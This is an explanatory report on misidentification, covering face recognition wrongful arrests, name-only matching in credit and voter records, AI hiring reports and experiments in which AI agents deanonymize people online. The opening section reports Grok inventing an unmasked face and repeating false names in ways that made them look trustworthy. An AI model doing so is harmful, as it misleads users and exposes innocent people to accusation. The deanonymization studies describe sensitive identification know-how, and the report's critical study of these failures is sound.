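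This kind of fraud is well suited to questions asked in the first hours after an attack, when careful newsrooms may report only that nobody has identified the man in the video. A fake page can give a full name, an age and a job. If a chatbot selects the page that answers the user's question most directly, it may well pick the fake over honest reports that contain no answer.

### Inventing a clue and repeating one

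In Minneapolis, Grok generated a false clue. In the Mallinson and Crabtree cases, it repeated someone else's false claim in a way that made it look more trustworthy. Someone who reads a name in a post can look at the account behind it, notice that it is new or has an odd address, and ignore it. Someone who reads the same name in a chatbot's answer may never see that account, or may assume that the chatbot has checked it.

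A safeguard against one problem can easily miss the other. Comparing the unmasked picture with the bystander's video would have shown at once that the face was invented, because the video shows only a mask. A rule that every factual claim must have a source would also have kept the face from counting as evidence, because the picture wasn't based on any photograph of it. But that rule would have allowed the Crabtree claim, which had a page to cite. To catch that error, a research agent has to trace the claim to its earliest version and ask how whoever published it could have known. Refusing to edit photographs would have protected the two Steve Groves from the fake face, but it would not have helped Mallinson.

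Laundering also makes corroboration unreliable. Someone who sees Mallinson's name on the fake account and then asks Grok seems to have two sources, but Grok is only repeating the account. The tweet about the police scanner gave Tripathi's name the same false support in Boston. Asking a second chatbot would not necessarily help, since it might find the same page.

When someone shares an invented clue, the evidence that it was invented can get lost. On X, readers could see that Grok had produced the picture after a user asked it to remove the mask. On Facebook, the picture appeared without that request, next to an appeal for help identifying the man. A person or research agent who found it there would have had no sign that it came from a chatbot, and could have searched for a match in good faith.

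## Arrests after mistaken face recognition matches

Police usually run face searches on genuine photographs rather than ones a chatbot has filled in, but a mistaken match can still put an innocent person in jail. Reporters and lawyers have documented at least 16 wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a mistaken match. Two of those arrested, Jalil Richardson of North Carolina and Angela Lipps of Tennessee, each spent months in jail over crimes committed in states they say they had never visited.

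### How a search finds a lookalike

A one-to-many face search compares a picture of an unknown person, which police call the probe image, with a large collection of pictures, which they call the gallery. The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in court for a Florida man named Robert Dillon, explains the steps. Software converts the probe into a template, a digital code that represents the face, and compares it with the template of every picture in the gallery. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the highest-scoring faces make up a candidate list, which can contain dozens or hundreds of faces.

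If the culprit is not in the gallery, the search still returns a list of candidates unless the operator sets a minimum score that no face reaches, and everyone on that list is the wrong person. Even when the culprit is in the gallery, he or she may be well down the list, below innocent people.

Police often quote the score as a percentage, which makes it easy to misread. A score of 93% measures how close the two templates are, not the chance that the two pictures show the same person. Some systems use a scale from zero to 1,000 instead.

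A bigger gallery makes the wrong candidates more convincing. Suppose one person in a million looks enough like a thief to fool someone who met the thief once. A gallery of 10,000 mugshots probably contains no such lookalike, so if the thief isn't in it either, the best match may be visibly wrong. FACES, a system run by a Florida sheriff's office, held more than 38.5 million mugshots and licence photographs in 2022. If each showed a different person, about 38 of them would be such lookalikes, and the search is designed to rank them at the top of its results.

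Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that most face recognition algorithms tested by NIST, the US standards institute, have shown bias, although the top-ranked ones now show very small differences between groups of people. A low false positive rate on a benchmark is a poor guide to a particular police search, because the rate depends on the minimum score for a match and the quality of the pictures. Licence photographs and mugshots show a face from the front in good light, whereas a still from a security camera may be blurred, shadowed and taken from an angle. The complaint in Dillon's case alleges that police searched with a phone photograph of a computer screen playing the footage.

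### Jalil Richardson and the stolen car

In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from a stranger in a supermarket car park. When he tried to register it, he learned that it was stolen. The seller had given him a fake Georgia ID, and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office recovered surveillance video of the car park. A deputy used face recognition to match the suspect to a man named Richardson, who lived nearly 400 miles away in Charlotte, according to WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*.

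Richardson's wife told Action News Jax that officers had told the couple he was an "85% match" and gave that as the reason for charging him (*Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom*). Police had also shown the buyer a photo lineup, and they obtained a warrant after he picked Richardson.

Richardson learned about the warrant when he called the police to his home over an unrelated disturbance. He spent 33 days in jail in Charlotte and 50 in Jacksonville. His timecards showed he was at work in North Carolina when the seller handed over the car. His lawyer tried for months to present them, and prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, more than a year after the sale. By then he had lost his job and his home. A phone call to his employer would probably have turned up the timecards before anyone applied for a warrant.

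The sheriff's office defended the arrest by saying that face recognition was "one tool, but certainly not the only tool" behind it. The only other evidence police are known to have had was the lineup, which was much weaker than it looked. Police normally fill a lineup with pictures of people who resemble the suspect. The software had selected Richardson because he resembled the seller. The others resembled Richardson, so they probably looked less like the seller than he did. The ACLU argues that a witness who picks the software's candidate from such a lineup repeats the match without corroborating it.

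Witnesses sometimes choose someone from a lineup even when the culprit isn't in it, as students did in the staged-theft experiment. A mistaken face search match makes this more dangerous because it puts an innocent person in the lineup who is likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else there.

### Angela Lipps and the fake ID

In the spring of 2025, a woman using a fake ID stole money from several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar case, ran the photograph from the ID through their own face recognition software. The software returned a social media picture of Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, as a possible lead, according to her complaint (ABC News, *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match*, 2026).

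West Fargo passed the lead to Fargo's detectives. Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, later said that the detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance pictures of the woman in the banks. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) quotes his explanation that a person who uses a fake ID may not be the person pictured on it. Even a perfect match would therefore have identified only the woman on the card, without showing that she had robbed a bank.

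Fargo's detectives compared Lipps with the surveillance images only by eye. Her public defender, Jay Greenwood, told the radio station KFGO that the detectives used Facebook to see whether she looked like the woman in the video, "and then it kind of ended at that". They also looked at her driving licence photograph, according to IBTimes UK's *Facial Recognition Error Wrongfully Jails Tennessee Grandmother for Six Months*. In her complaint, Lipps says that she and the woman in the video differed in build, facial features and tattoos. West Fargo's police, who had found the match, decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

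A police timeline in an article by Coen (2026), *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*, shows how long the mistake lasted:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 July | Prosecutors charge Lipps; a judge issues a warrant and approves extradition |
| 14 July | Officers arrest her in Tennessee |
| 30 October | She arrives at the jail in Fargo's county |
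| 5 December | Fargo police learn that she is in custody, by their account |
| 12 December | Her lawyer tells prosecutors about evidence that may clear her |
| 19 December | A detective and a prosecutor interview her |
| 23 December | Police and prosecutors decide that her involvement is "not definitive" |

She left jail on Christmas Eve, after 163 days. Part of the delay arose because Tennessee first dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. The theft case ended within two weeks of her lawyer's message, because bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee during the thefts. Nothing in the timeline suggests that anyone had asked for those records or spoken to her about the thefts in the previous five months.

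Zibolski at first defended the arrest by saying that a prosecutor and a judge had both reviewed it. But they could judge only what was in the detective's file, which contained no bank records because nobody had collected them. A week later he acknowledged mistakes but did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. She is suing for $10 million. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported in December that the city denies her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case.

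### What the count of wrongful arrests includes

The American Civil Liberties Union publishes a list of known cases. In April 2026, Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* named 14 people, including Lipps and Dillon, and gave the date and place of each arrest. In July 2026, the organisation's complaint for Dillon added Richardson, bringing the total to 15.

Another case, not on the earlier list, has since come to light and brings the total to 16. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face match, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. Other compilers have found fewer cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits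 of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine as of March 2026.

A case can enter these counts only after it becomes public, which may take years. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, spent six months in jail after her arrest in June 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland, and her case became public in April 2026. When Maryland police asked for a warrant, they did not tell the court that they were relying on a face match. Someone in her position who never found out about the search, or who pleaded guilty to get out of jail, would probably never be counted.

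Disputed cases are also missing, such as that of Willie Lynch, whom Jacksonville detectives arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug sale after a face recognition search that gave a low confidence score. Lynch maintained that the software had picked the wrong man, but the court did not give him enough access to the records to challenge the match.

Most of the people on the list are Black, though Dillon and some of the others are white. Yu and Wessler cite studies that found more false matches among people of colour, women, the young and the old. The list is not enough to calculate an error rate, which would also require the number of searches police ran and how often a search led them to the right person.

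### Why "lead only" rules failed

Florence's police department already had a policy that a face match was a lead and could not establish identity on its own, according to Osorio's complaint. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, who obtained the warrant for Dillon, had a similar order that described search results as "strictly investigative leads". McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames police there for treating candidate matches as sufficient grounds for arrest.

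Dillon's complaint gives his side of what happened under that order. In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's with him. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which later arrested Richardson, ran the search and reported "a 93% match on facial features". The sergeant allegedly did not say that the match was only a lead, or how many other candidates the software had returned.

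The investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, then collected evidence suggesting that Dillon was the wrong man. The restaurant's manager had told him that the man he was looking for was a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. When O'Connell phoned him, Dillon said he had never visited the city and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Licence-plate cameras had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county around the day of the incident. The plate check was weak evidence, since a driver can miss the cameras or use another car. The distance was much stronger evidence, because people rarely become regulars at a restaurant that far from home.

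According to the complaint, O'Connell left all of this out of his warrant application. He did include a lineup in which the manager, more than two months after the incident, said she was completely sure that Dillon was the man. He noted that she had chosen "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters", who had run the search. A judge could easily have read that as two separate identifications. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

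A "lead only" rule bars officers from relying on the match alone, but it may not specify what else they need. The order in Jacksonville Beach gave no guidance on how to corroborate a match or rule it out, so an officer could add a lineup and appear to have complied. In more than half of the 15 cases the ACLU counted, a witness picked the software's candidate from a lineup. In others, including Williams's, an officer who already knew about the match looked at the two pictures and agreed with it.

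The warning can also disappear as the name is passed along. In Williams's case, a bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a face search and sent back her name. The investigator told police in the first Maryland county that the name came from face recognition. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. This made an anonymous person's search result sound as if someone had recognized her and police had already investigated her, and the message didn't say it was only a lead.

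### How people check a computer's suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestion. It weakens the usual safeguard of having a person approve each match, because the reviewer sees the software's answer before forming an opinion.

Comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult even for specialists. According to the ACLU's complaint, professional examiners made errors about 30% of the time on average in simulated face search tasks. Detectives with less training are unlikely to do better. But the 30% figure reflects both the difficulty of the task and the influence of the computer. To separate the two, an experiment would have to give two groups the same pairs of faces and show the computer's suggestion to only one group.

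The arrests suggest that a face recognition match can strongly influence police. Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff, although Yu and Wessler report that both visibly differed from the suspects. Oliver's arms were covered in tattoos, and Woodruff was eight months pregnant. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man they wanted. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. But these examples come from a list of failures, which would leave out cases like West Fargo's decision not to charge anyone, so they can't show how often officers reject a bad match.

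A research agent that gives a reporter or detective one name and a high score encourages the same mistake. Having a second AI model compare the two faces would add little, because the first search chose the face for its resemblance. Evidence of where the person was at the time is more useful because it does not depend on the face. Richardson had timecards, Lipps had bank records, and Kimberlee Williams had social media posts tagged with locations in Oklahoma. An agent might have found Williams's posts without special access.

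### New rules in Detroit, Indiana and Fargo

Detroit changed its rules to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020. Officers there may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup. Indiana has put a similar protection into state law. Detroit's rule is more useful than a general warning because it prohibits the specific combination that keeps failing. The same rule in Florida should have stopped the warrant for Dillon, and probably the one for Richardson unless police had evidence they have not described.

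It is harder to tell whether the rule works in practice. The ACLU lists three Detroit arrests, in 2019, 2020 and 2023. The absence of a later one is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to become public. More than 20 US cities and other jurisdictions have gone further and banned police from using face recognition.

The Fargo Police Department adopted its policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), on 25 March 2026, the day after its chief's apology. Under the policy, officers should submit every available picture of the suspect and may send requests only to approved intelligence centres, not to other police departments. They must record how many leads the search returned. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, a supervisor must check that independent evidence supports the match.

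The limit on who may run searches would have kept West Fargo's result out of the case against Lipps. The requirement for independent evidence might have led someone to her bank records, which the policy gives as an example of how to confirm an identity. Another example is "review of open social media accounts". A detective could do this by finding posts that show where a suspect was on the day of the crime, or by looking at her Facebook photographs and deciding that she resembles the woman in the video, as Lipps's lawyer says Fargo's detectives did.

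Courts may also put pressure on individual officers. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the Florence detective who had him arrested. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective was not immune from the suit at this stage. Osorio says police did nothing to corroborate the match. In many of the other cases, police can cite a lineup, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as corroboration.

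## Name matching in credit reports and background checks

Companies that check credit or vet job applicants mostly match names, so a namesake can cause the same trouble as a lookalike in a face search. But names and birth dates are easier to count than resemblances, which lets statisticians estimate how many innocent people will match before a search is run.

### Sergio Ramirez and the "terrorist list"

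On 27 February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law. After the couple chose a car and agreed on a price, the dealership ran a credit check on both of them. The report on Ramirez came from TransUnion, one of the three big US credit reporting agencies. It included an alert that his name matched a name in the "OFAC database".

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, and US businesses generally may not deal with anyone on it. A salesman told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell him the car because his name was on a "terrorist list", and his wife bought it in her own name.

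*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in the lawsuit that followed, describes how the alert worked. TransUnion began selling it in 2002 as an addition to its ordinary credit reports. Software compared only the customer's first and last names with those on OFAC's list, although credit agencies normally also have a person's birth date and address. If both names matched, TransUnion added an alert to the report. Thousands of law-abiding Americans share a first and last name with somebody on the list.

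According to SCOTUSblog, Ramirez's name matched two entries, and he was neither man. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled as terrorists by credit agency* (2021) describes his name as similar but not identical to a listed one. Both accounts can be true if the entry included a middle name or a second surname, which the software would have ignored.

TransUnion regarded these alerts as "potential" matches, but the alert the dealership received did not include that word. The alert was correct that the names matched, but the salesman took it to be about the man in front of him, much as police have treated a face recognition lead as an identification.

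Ramirez asked TransUnion for his credit file the next day, and the copy he received did not mention the alert. A day later, TransUnion sent a separate letter telling him that he was a potential match. He consulted a lawyer and cancelled a trip to Mexico. TransUnion eventually removed the alert.

### How much a clue is worth

Deciding whether two records describe the same person is called record linkage. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard method in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). For each detail that the two records share, the method uses two probabilities, which are how likely the agreement would be if the records belonged to one person and how likely it would be if they belonged to two different people. The first probability divided by the second gives the weight given to that detail. A match on a rare surname has more weight than a match on Smith, because two different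 people are more likely to share the surname Smith.

Suppose a driver knocks down a cyclist in a city of 100,000 people and drives away. A witness recognised the model of the car and heard a passenger call the driver Martin. One resident in 200 is called Martin and one in 500 drives that model. A research agent searches public posts and finds a Martin who drives that model.

About 500 residents are called Martin, and about one of them will own that model by chance. If the driver lives in the city, the agent should therefore expect two matches, the driver and one innocent man, so the Martin it found has roughly an even chance of being the driver.

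The witness also saw a hospital parking permit on the windscreen. One resident in 50 has such a permit, so if the Martin the agent found has one too, the odds that he is the driver rise from even to 50 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

| Evidence that matches | Innocent residents expected to match | Chance that a matching resident is the driver |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 0.001% |
| First name | 500 | 0.2% |
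| First name and car | 1 | 50% |
| First name, car and permit | 0.02 | 98% |
| First name, car and a post repeating them | 1 | 50% |

The last row replaces the permit with a forum post saying that the driver was a Martin in that model of car. If the poster got this from the witness's account, the post would exist whether or not the agent had found the right Martin. Its weight is therefore 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

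Clues can overlap even when one isn't a copy of another. Suppose the hospital leases that model of car to its staff, so that one in four of the car's drivers has a permit. The permit is then much more common among innocent Martins who drive the car than in the city as a whole. Finding a permit therefore multiplies the odds by 4 instead of 50, and the chance that the agent has the right man is 80%. An agent that used the citywide permit rate would report 98%.

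The calculation also assumes that the driver lives in the city. If the chance of that were only one in ten, the name and the car together would give a probability of 9%, and adding the permit would raise it to 83%.

Fellegi and Sunter's method also gives weight to disagreements. Suppose clerical mistakes make two records of the same person show different birth dates one time in 50. Two different people almost always have different birth dates, so a mismatch divides the odds that the records belong to one person by about 50. That would lower a 50% chance to about 2%. Many entries on OFAC's list include a birth date, so TransUnion could have used birth dates to rule out a lot of the people who only shared a name with someone on the list.

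The method combines the weights into a score for each pair of records. It links pairs with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and sends the rest to a clerk for review. With only a name and a car as evidence, Martin's case would go to the clerk as a lead.

TransUnion's alerts could be so unreliable because the base rate is low, meaning that very few credit applicants are on OFAC's list. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of every 10 million applicants are on the list, and that one innocent applicant in 10,000 shares a name with somebody on it. The software would flag all ten listed people and about 1,000 innocent ones, so about 99% of its alerts would be about the wrong person. A customer who knew only that one innocent applicant in 10,000 sets off an alert would probably think the alerts very reliable.

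### Voters with the same name and birthday

Matching on birth date as well as name is much more reliable than matching on name alone, but in a large enough population, many people will still share both. For example, 1,000 men named Robert Smith form almost 500,000 pairs. If their birth dates were spread evenly over 50 years, or about 18,000 possible dates, around 27 of those pairs would share a full date of birth.

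Some US states have compared their voter rolls to look for people who vote twice. The Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck, a programme run from Kansas, sent participating states lists of registrations that had the same first name, last name and birth date as a registration in another state.

Sharad Goel, Marc Meredith and colleagues tested how well such matches find double voters in *One Person, One Vote* (2020). They counted the pairs of votes in the 2012 presidential election that shared a name and birth date, then subtracted the number expected by coincidence. They estimated that about one voter in 4,000 had voted twice. That estimate may be too high, because an audit suggested that small errors in the electronic records of who voted could account for some of the apparent double votes.

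For some states, the researchers also had parts of voters' social security numbers, which let them distinguish namesakes from people registered in two places. They used these data to examine a proposal to prevent double votes by deleting the older of two registrations that share a name and birth date. They found that this could impede about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented.

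If officials treated each match as an accusation of double voting, they would therefore be right at most about once in 300 times, and less often in practice, because the ratio leaves out registrations that nobody used to vote. Each match still looks convincing on its own, because few people who saw two records for a Robert Smith with the same date of birth would guess that they belonged to different men.

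Some of the matched records do belong to one person. Someone who moves to another state may stay on the old state's voter roll for years without voting twice in any election. The match is then correct, but an accusation of fraud would still be false.

The last four digits of a Social Security number distinguish namesakes well, because two strangers share them only about one time in 10,000. Research agents working from public material will rarely have an identifier that reliable. They can instead use details such as a middle name, a past employer or a home town, but each of these is common enough that an agent would need several matches, from sources that did not copy one another.

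### The legal duty to be accurate

Credit agencies have had to meet a legal standard for matching since Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970. The act covers consumer reporting agencies, which collect information about people and sell reports on them to lenders, landlords, employers and others. These agencies must "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". If an agency wilfully breaks this rule, the person affected can claim either actual losses or between $100 and $1,000, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

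The duty applies to an agency's procedures, so an error in a report does not by itself prove a violation. An agency that compared names, birth dates and addresses might still confuse two people with similar details, but it could argue that it had acted reasonably. TransUnion had a weaker argument because it had chosen to compare only names.

In November 2021, *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures*, from the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), stated that a consumer reporting agency that matches information to people by first and last name alone is not using the reasonable procedures the law requires. The opinion covered similar names as well as identical ones. It described name-only matching as one example of inadequate matching, so an agency could not comply just by adding another weak check.

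The CFPB withdrew that guidance on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other documents, after a review that had begun the month before. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and planned to keep reviewing which documents to retain.

Agencies would be unwise to treat the withdrawal as permission to match by name alone. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the bureau did not dispute the content of any of the documents it withdrew. Its stated reason was a new policy of generally not issuing guidance. The act has not changed, and the bureau had never presented its reading as new. The CFPB's director said in *Statement Regarding the Advisory Opinion to Curb False Identity Matching* that courts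 had "repeatedly confirmed" that matching by name alone breaks the law. Someone whom an agency confuses with a namesake can still sue and cite those rulings. But the regulator is now less likely to step in first, so more depends on people finding out about the error and hiring a lawyer.

### Why most of the people flagged could not sue

Ramirez sued in 2012 on behalf of the 8,185 people who had received a letter like his between 1 January and 26 July 2011. The jury awarded each of them nearly $1,000 for the violations and more than $6,000 in punitive damages, according to the Federalist Society. That came to about $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to $40 million.

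In June 2021 the Supreme Court overturned the award. A person can sue in a US federal court only if they have suffered a concrete harm, even if a company broke the law. The harm must be closely related to one that American courts have traditionally recognised, such as physical injury, financial loss or damage to reputation.

TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of the 8,185 people to potential creditors during those seven months. The court ruled that labelling them possible terrorists to another business had harmed their reputations, so they could sue over the careless matching. It ruled that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm, because no outside business had seen the alerts in their TransUnion files.

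Ramirez also claimed that TransUnion had mailed people incomplete information. The court ruled that only he could sue over this. Nobody else in the group had shown that they had even opened the mailings, SCOTUSblog reported.

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by the court's three liberals. He wrote that the people whose reports had stayed inside the company were also harmed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*. Justice Elena Kagan added that the court was for the first time turning away a group that Congress had specifically allowed to sue.

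The majority's distinction is a sensible measure of damage already done, since a wrong name that stays in a file has not yet kept anyone from getting a car or a job. But it is a poor measure of how careful the company was, because the software made the same mistake about all 8,185 people, and whether it harmed them depended mostly on whether they happened to apply for credit that spring. Someone testing a research agent should also count the wrong links that stay in its drafts and stored notes, because a later search may retrieve them.

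State courts do not have to follow the federal rule. Fliegel and Simons (2026) report in *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* that a California court has let people sue under the act without showing a concrete injury, although the state's appeal courts disagree on this. Some people in the position of the 6,332 may therefore still be able to sue there.

### AI reports on job applicants

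Suppose an employer asks a research agent to look into an applicant named Daniel Reyes, and the agent finds a news story about a Daniel Reyes who was convicted of fraud. If the agent includes the story in its report after checking only the name, it has done what TransUnion did. The employer may reject the applicant without telling him why.

If the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers the report, the employer must tell Reyes and get his permission before obtaining it, and must notify him again before rejecting him because of it. He can then dispute the mistake. Background check companies have had to follow these rules for decades, but no court has settled whether they apply to AI companies that assess applicants.

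The main test is a lawsuit that two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, filed in January 2026 against Eightfold AI, whose software ranks applicants. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, accuses the company of using hidden AI to collect "sensitive and often inaccurate information" about applicants and to score them from 0 to 5. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) explains that such recruitment platforms can take in millions of profiles, add publicly available data and give the employer a ranked shortlist.

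The plaintiffs allege that this information included social media profiles, location data and online activity. According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), they also allege that Eightfold labelled applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human had read their applications, and gave them no way to report errors. The plaintiffs want the court to treat Eightfold as a consumer reporting agency and its scores as consumer reports.

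Eightfold denies the allegations and says it works with data that candidates share intentionally or that its customers provide. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises its argument that it only makes software, which employers build into their own systems for internal use. If that is right, the law would not apply to Eightfold.

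Much of the dispute is therefore about where the information came from and who assessed it. A tool that an employer uses only to sort the CVs applicants have sent in looks like a spreadsheet. But a vendor that gathers material about applicants from elsewhere, evaluates it and sells the result to an employer looks much more like a background check company, whether or not a language model does the work. The complaint describes Eightfold as that kind of vendor, while Eightfold describes its product as a sorting tool, so the facts may matter as much as the reading of the law.

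Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled by early September, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). In 2024 the CFPB issued guidance that the act covers algorithmic scores of job applicants, but it rescinded that guidance in 2025 as well, so the judge has to interpret the act without it.

A win for the plaintiffs would probably affect many companies that sell agent-written reports on applicants, since those agents routinely collect material from outside the application. It might not cover an employer that runs a general-purpose agent on its own computers, because the employer would not be selling a report. Chatbots that mix up people who share a name when answering a user's question are even less like the credit agencies Congress had in mind. Daniel Reyes could lose the job in the same way if any of these systems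 confused him with the fraudster.

Some states regulate employers directly. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. Reyes would then know that the employer had used AI, but he would also need to see the news story in the report to say that it was about another man.

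## Experiments in which AI agents identify people

Statisticians can estimate how many people share a name and a birth date, but nobody keeps figures on how many share the looser clues that research agents often rely on, such as a career history, a hobby or a favourite phrase. To learn how often an agent names the wrong person, researchers therefore have to test it on people whose identity they already know, as several groups did in 2026. The best agents were usually right when they named someone with high confidence, but few of the tests included people the agent could not have found.

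### Four tests on the open web

Lermen and colleagues made anonymous profiles of people whose identities they knew. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. Before the web agent saw a summary of a user's posts, a language model removed names, personal websites and anything else that would lead a search engine straight to the user.

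The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on 86. (These published counts leave one profile unaccounted for.) The researchers also tried three smaller groups: academics whose Reddit usernames revealed their real names, Reddit users who had posted their LinkedIn pages for career advice, and scientists whom the AI company Anthropic had interviewed about their use of AI. Anthropic had published the interview transcripts with some details removed.

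| Group | People | Right name | Wrong name | No name | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 90% | 67% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 72% | 52% |
| Career advice seekers on Reddit | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 90% | 25% |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 82% | 27% |

About one name in nine was wrong across the four groups. The lower precision for Reddit academics may be due to chance, since the agent named only 18 of them.

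The figures for the scientists are less certain because the researchers did not know who the scientists were. The researchers judged each match themselves and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the academic's public profile. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had run a similar test on the same interviews. Li's agent gave seven matches its top confidence rating, and Li accepted six after comparing the transcripts with the publications. In the seventh case, the agent had found papers by a similar group of authors, but the project described in the interview had probably not been published yet. Checking whether the details fit a scientist is reasonable, but it can miss another scientist who fits them equally well.

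People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to stay anonymous, and the agent has a page to find. Lermen and colleagues accept that recall would probably be lower for people who want to stay anonymous. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still apply to ordinary users, because a well-calibrated agent has no reason to guess wrongly about them more often. The results for the career advice group give this some support, since those users had revealed less about themselves and the agent mostly abstained instead of guessing. But every user in that group had a LinkedIn page, so the test could not show what the agent does when there is no page to find.

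### What a higher threshold costs

The web agent produced a single result for each group. To see how recall changes when an operator demands more certainty, the researchers switched to a matching system with a fixed pool of candidates. In one test, the system looked for the Hacker News accounts of 987 LinkedIn users. In two others, the researchers split people's Reddit histories in two, by date in one test and by forum in the other, and the system had to match the halves.

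| Test | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn page to Hacker News account | 89,000 | 54% | 45% |
| Older Reddit posts to newer ones | 10,000 | 67% | 38% |
| Film posts in one Reddit forum to film posts in others | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

Raising precision from 90% to 99% reduces wrong names from one in ten to one in a hundred. In the LinkedIn test, this meant losing only about a sixth of the correct identifications, which seems worthwhile if a wrong name could ruin somebody's life. The loss was more than 40% when the system matched older Reddit posts to newer ones.

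The film test was hard because most people revealed little. At 90% precision, the system found 3% of users who had discussed one film in both places, but 48% of those who had discussed ten or more. The number of candidates made less difference. When the LinkedIn pool grew from 1,000 accounts to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% to 55%.

### When the person may be missing

In all of these tests, the right person was there to find. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision when that isn't always true:

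precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1−π)F)

Here π is the base rate and T is recall. M is how often the agent names the wrong person when the right person is present, and F is how often it names someone when the right person is absent. The fraction divides the correct names by all the names the agent gives, including both kinds of wrong name.

For the Hacker News users, T was 67% and M was 7.4% (25 out of 338). Since π was 100%, F did not affect precision, which was 90%. The researchers did not run the web agent on people who were absent, so F is unknown. If F is also 7.4%, the agent names a wrong person equally often whether or not the right one is present. The table uses this assumption to show what would happen in 10,000 queries.

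| Base rate | Right names | Wrong names, right person present | Wrong names, right person absent | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,700 | 740 | 0 | 90% |
| 10% | 670 | 74 | 666 | 48% |
| 1% | 67 | 7 | 733 | 8% |

The agent is equally skilled in every row. At a base rate of 1%, it wrongly accuses about eleven people for each person it accuses correctly. A user who had read only that the agent was 90% precise would not know to expect this.

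The true F could be lower than 7.4%, because an agent that finds nobody suitable may stop. It could also be higher, because an agent usually chooses the right person over a similar one when both are candidates, but chooses the similar one when the right person is missing, as happens in police face searches.

*Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) comes closest to measuring F for a web agent. The researchers recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated phone location data around their real homes and workplaces. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out the two addresses and searched public sources for the person who lived at one and worked at the other. The researchers had searched by hand to decide which volunteers were identifiable.

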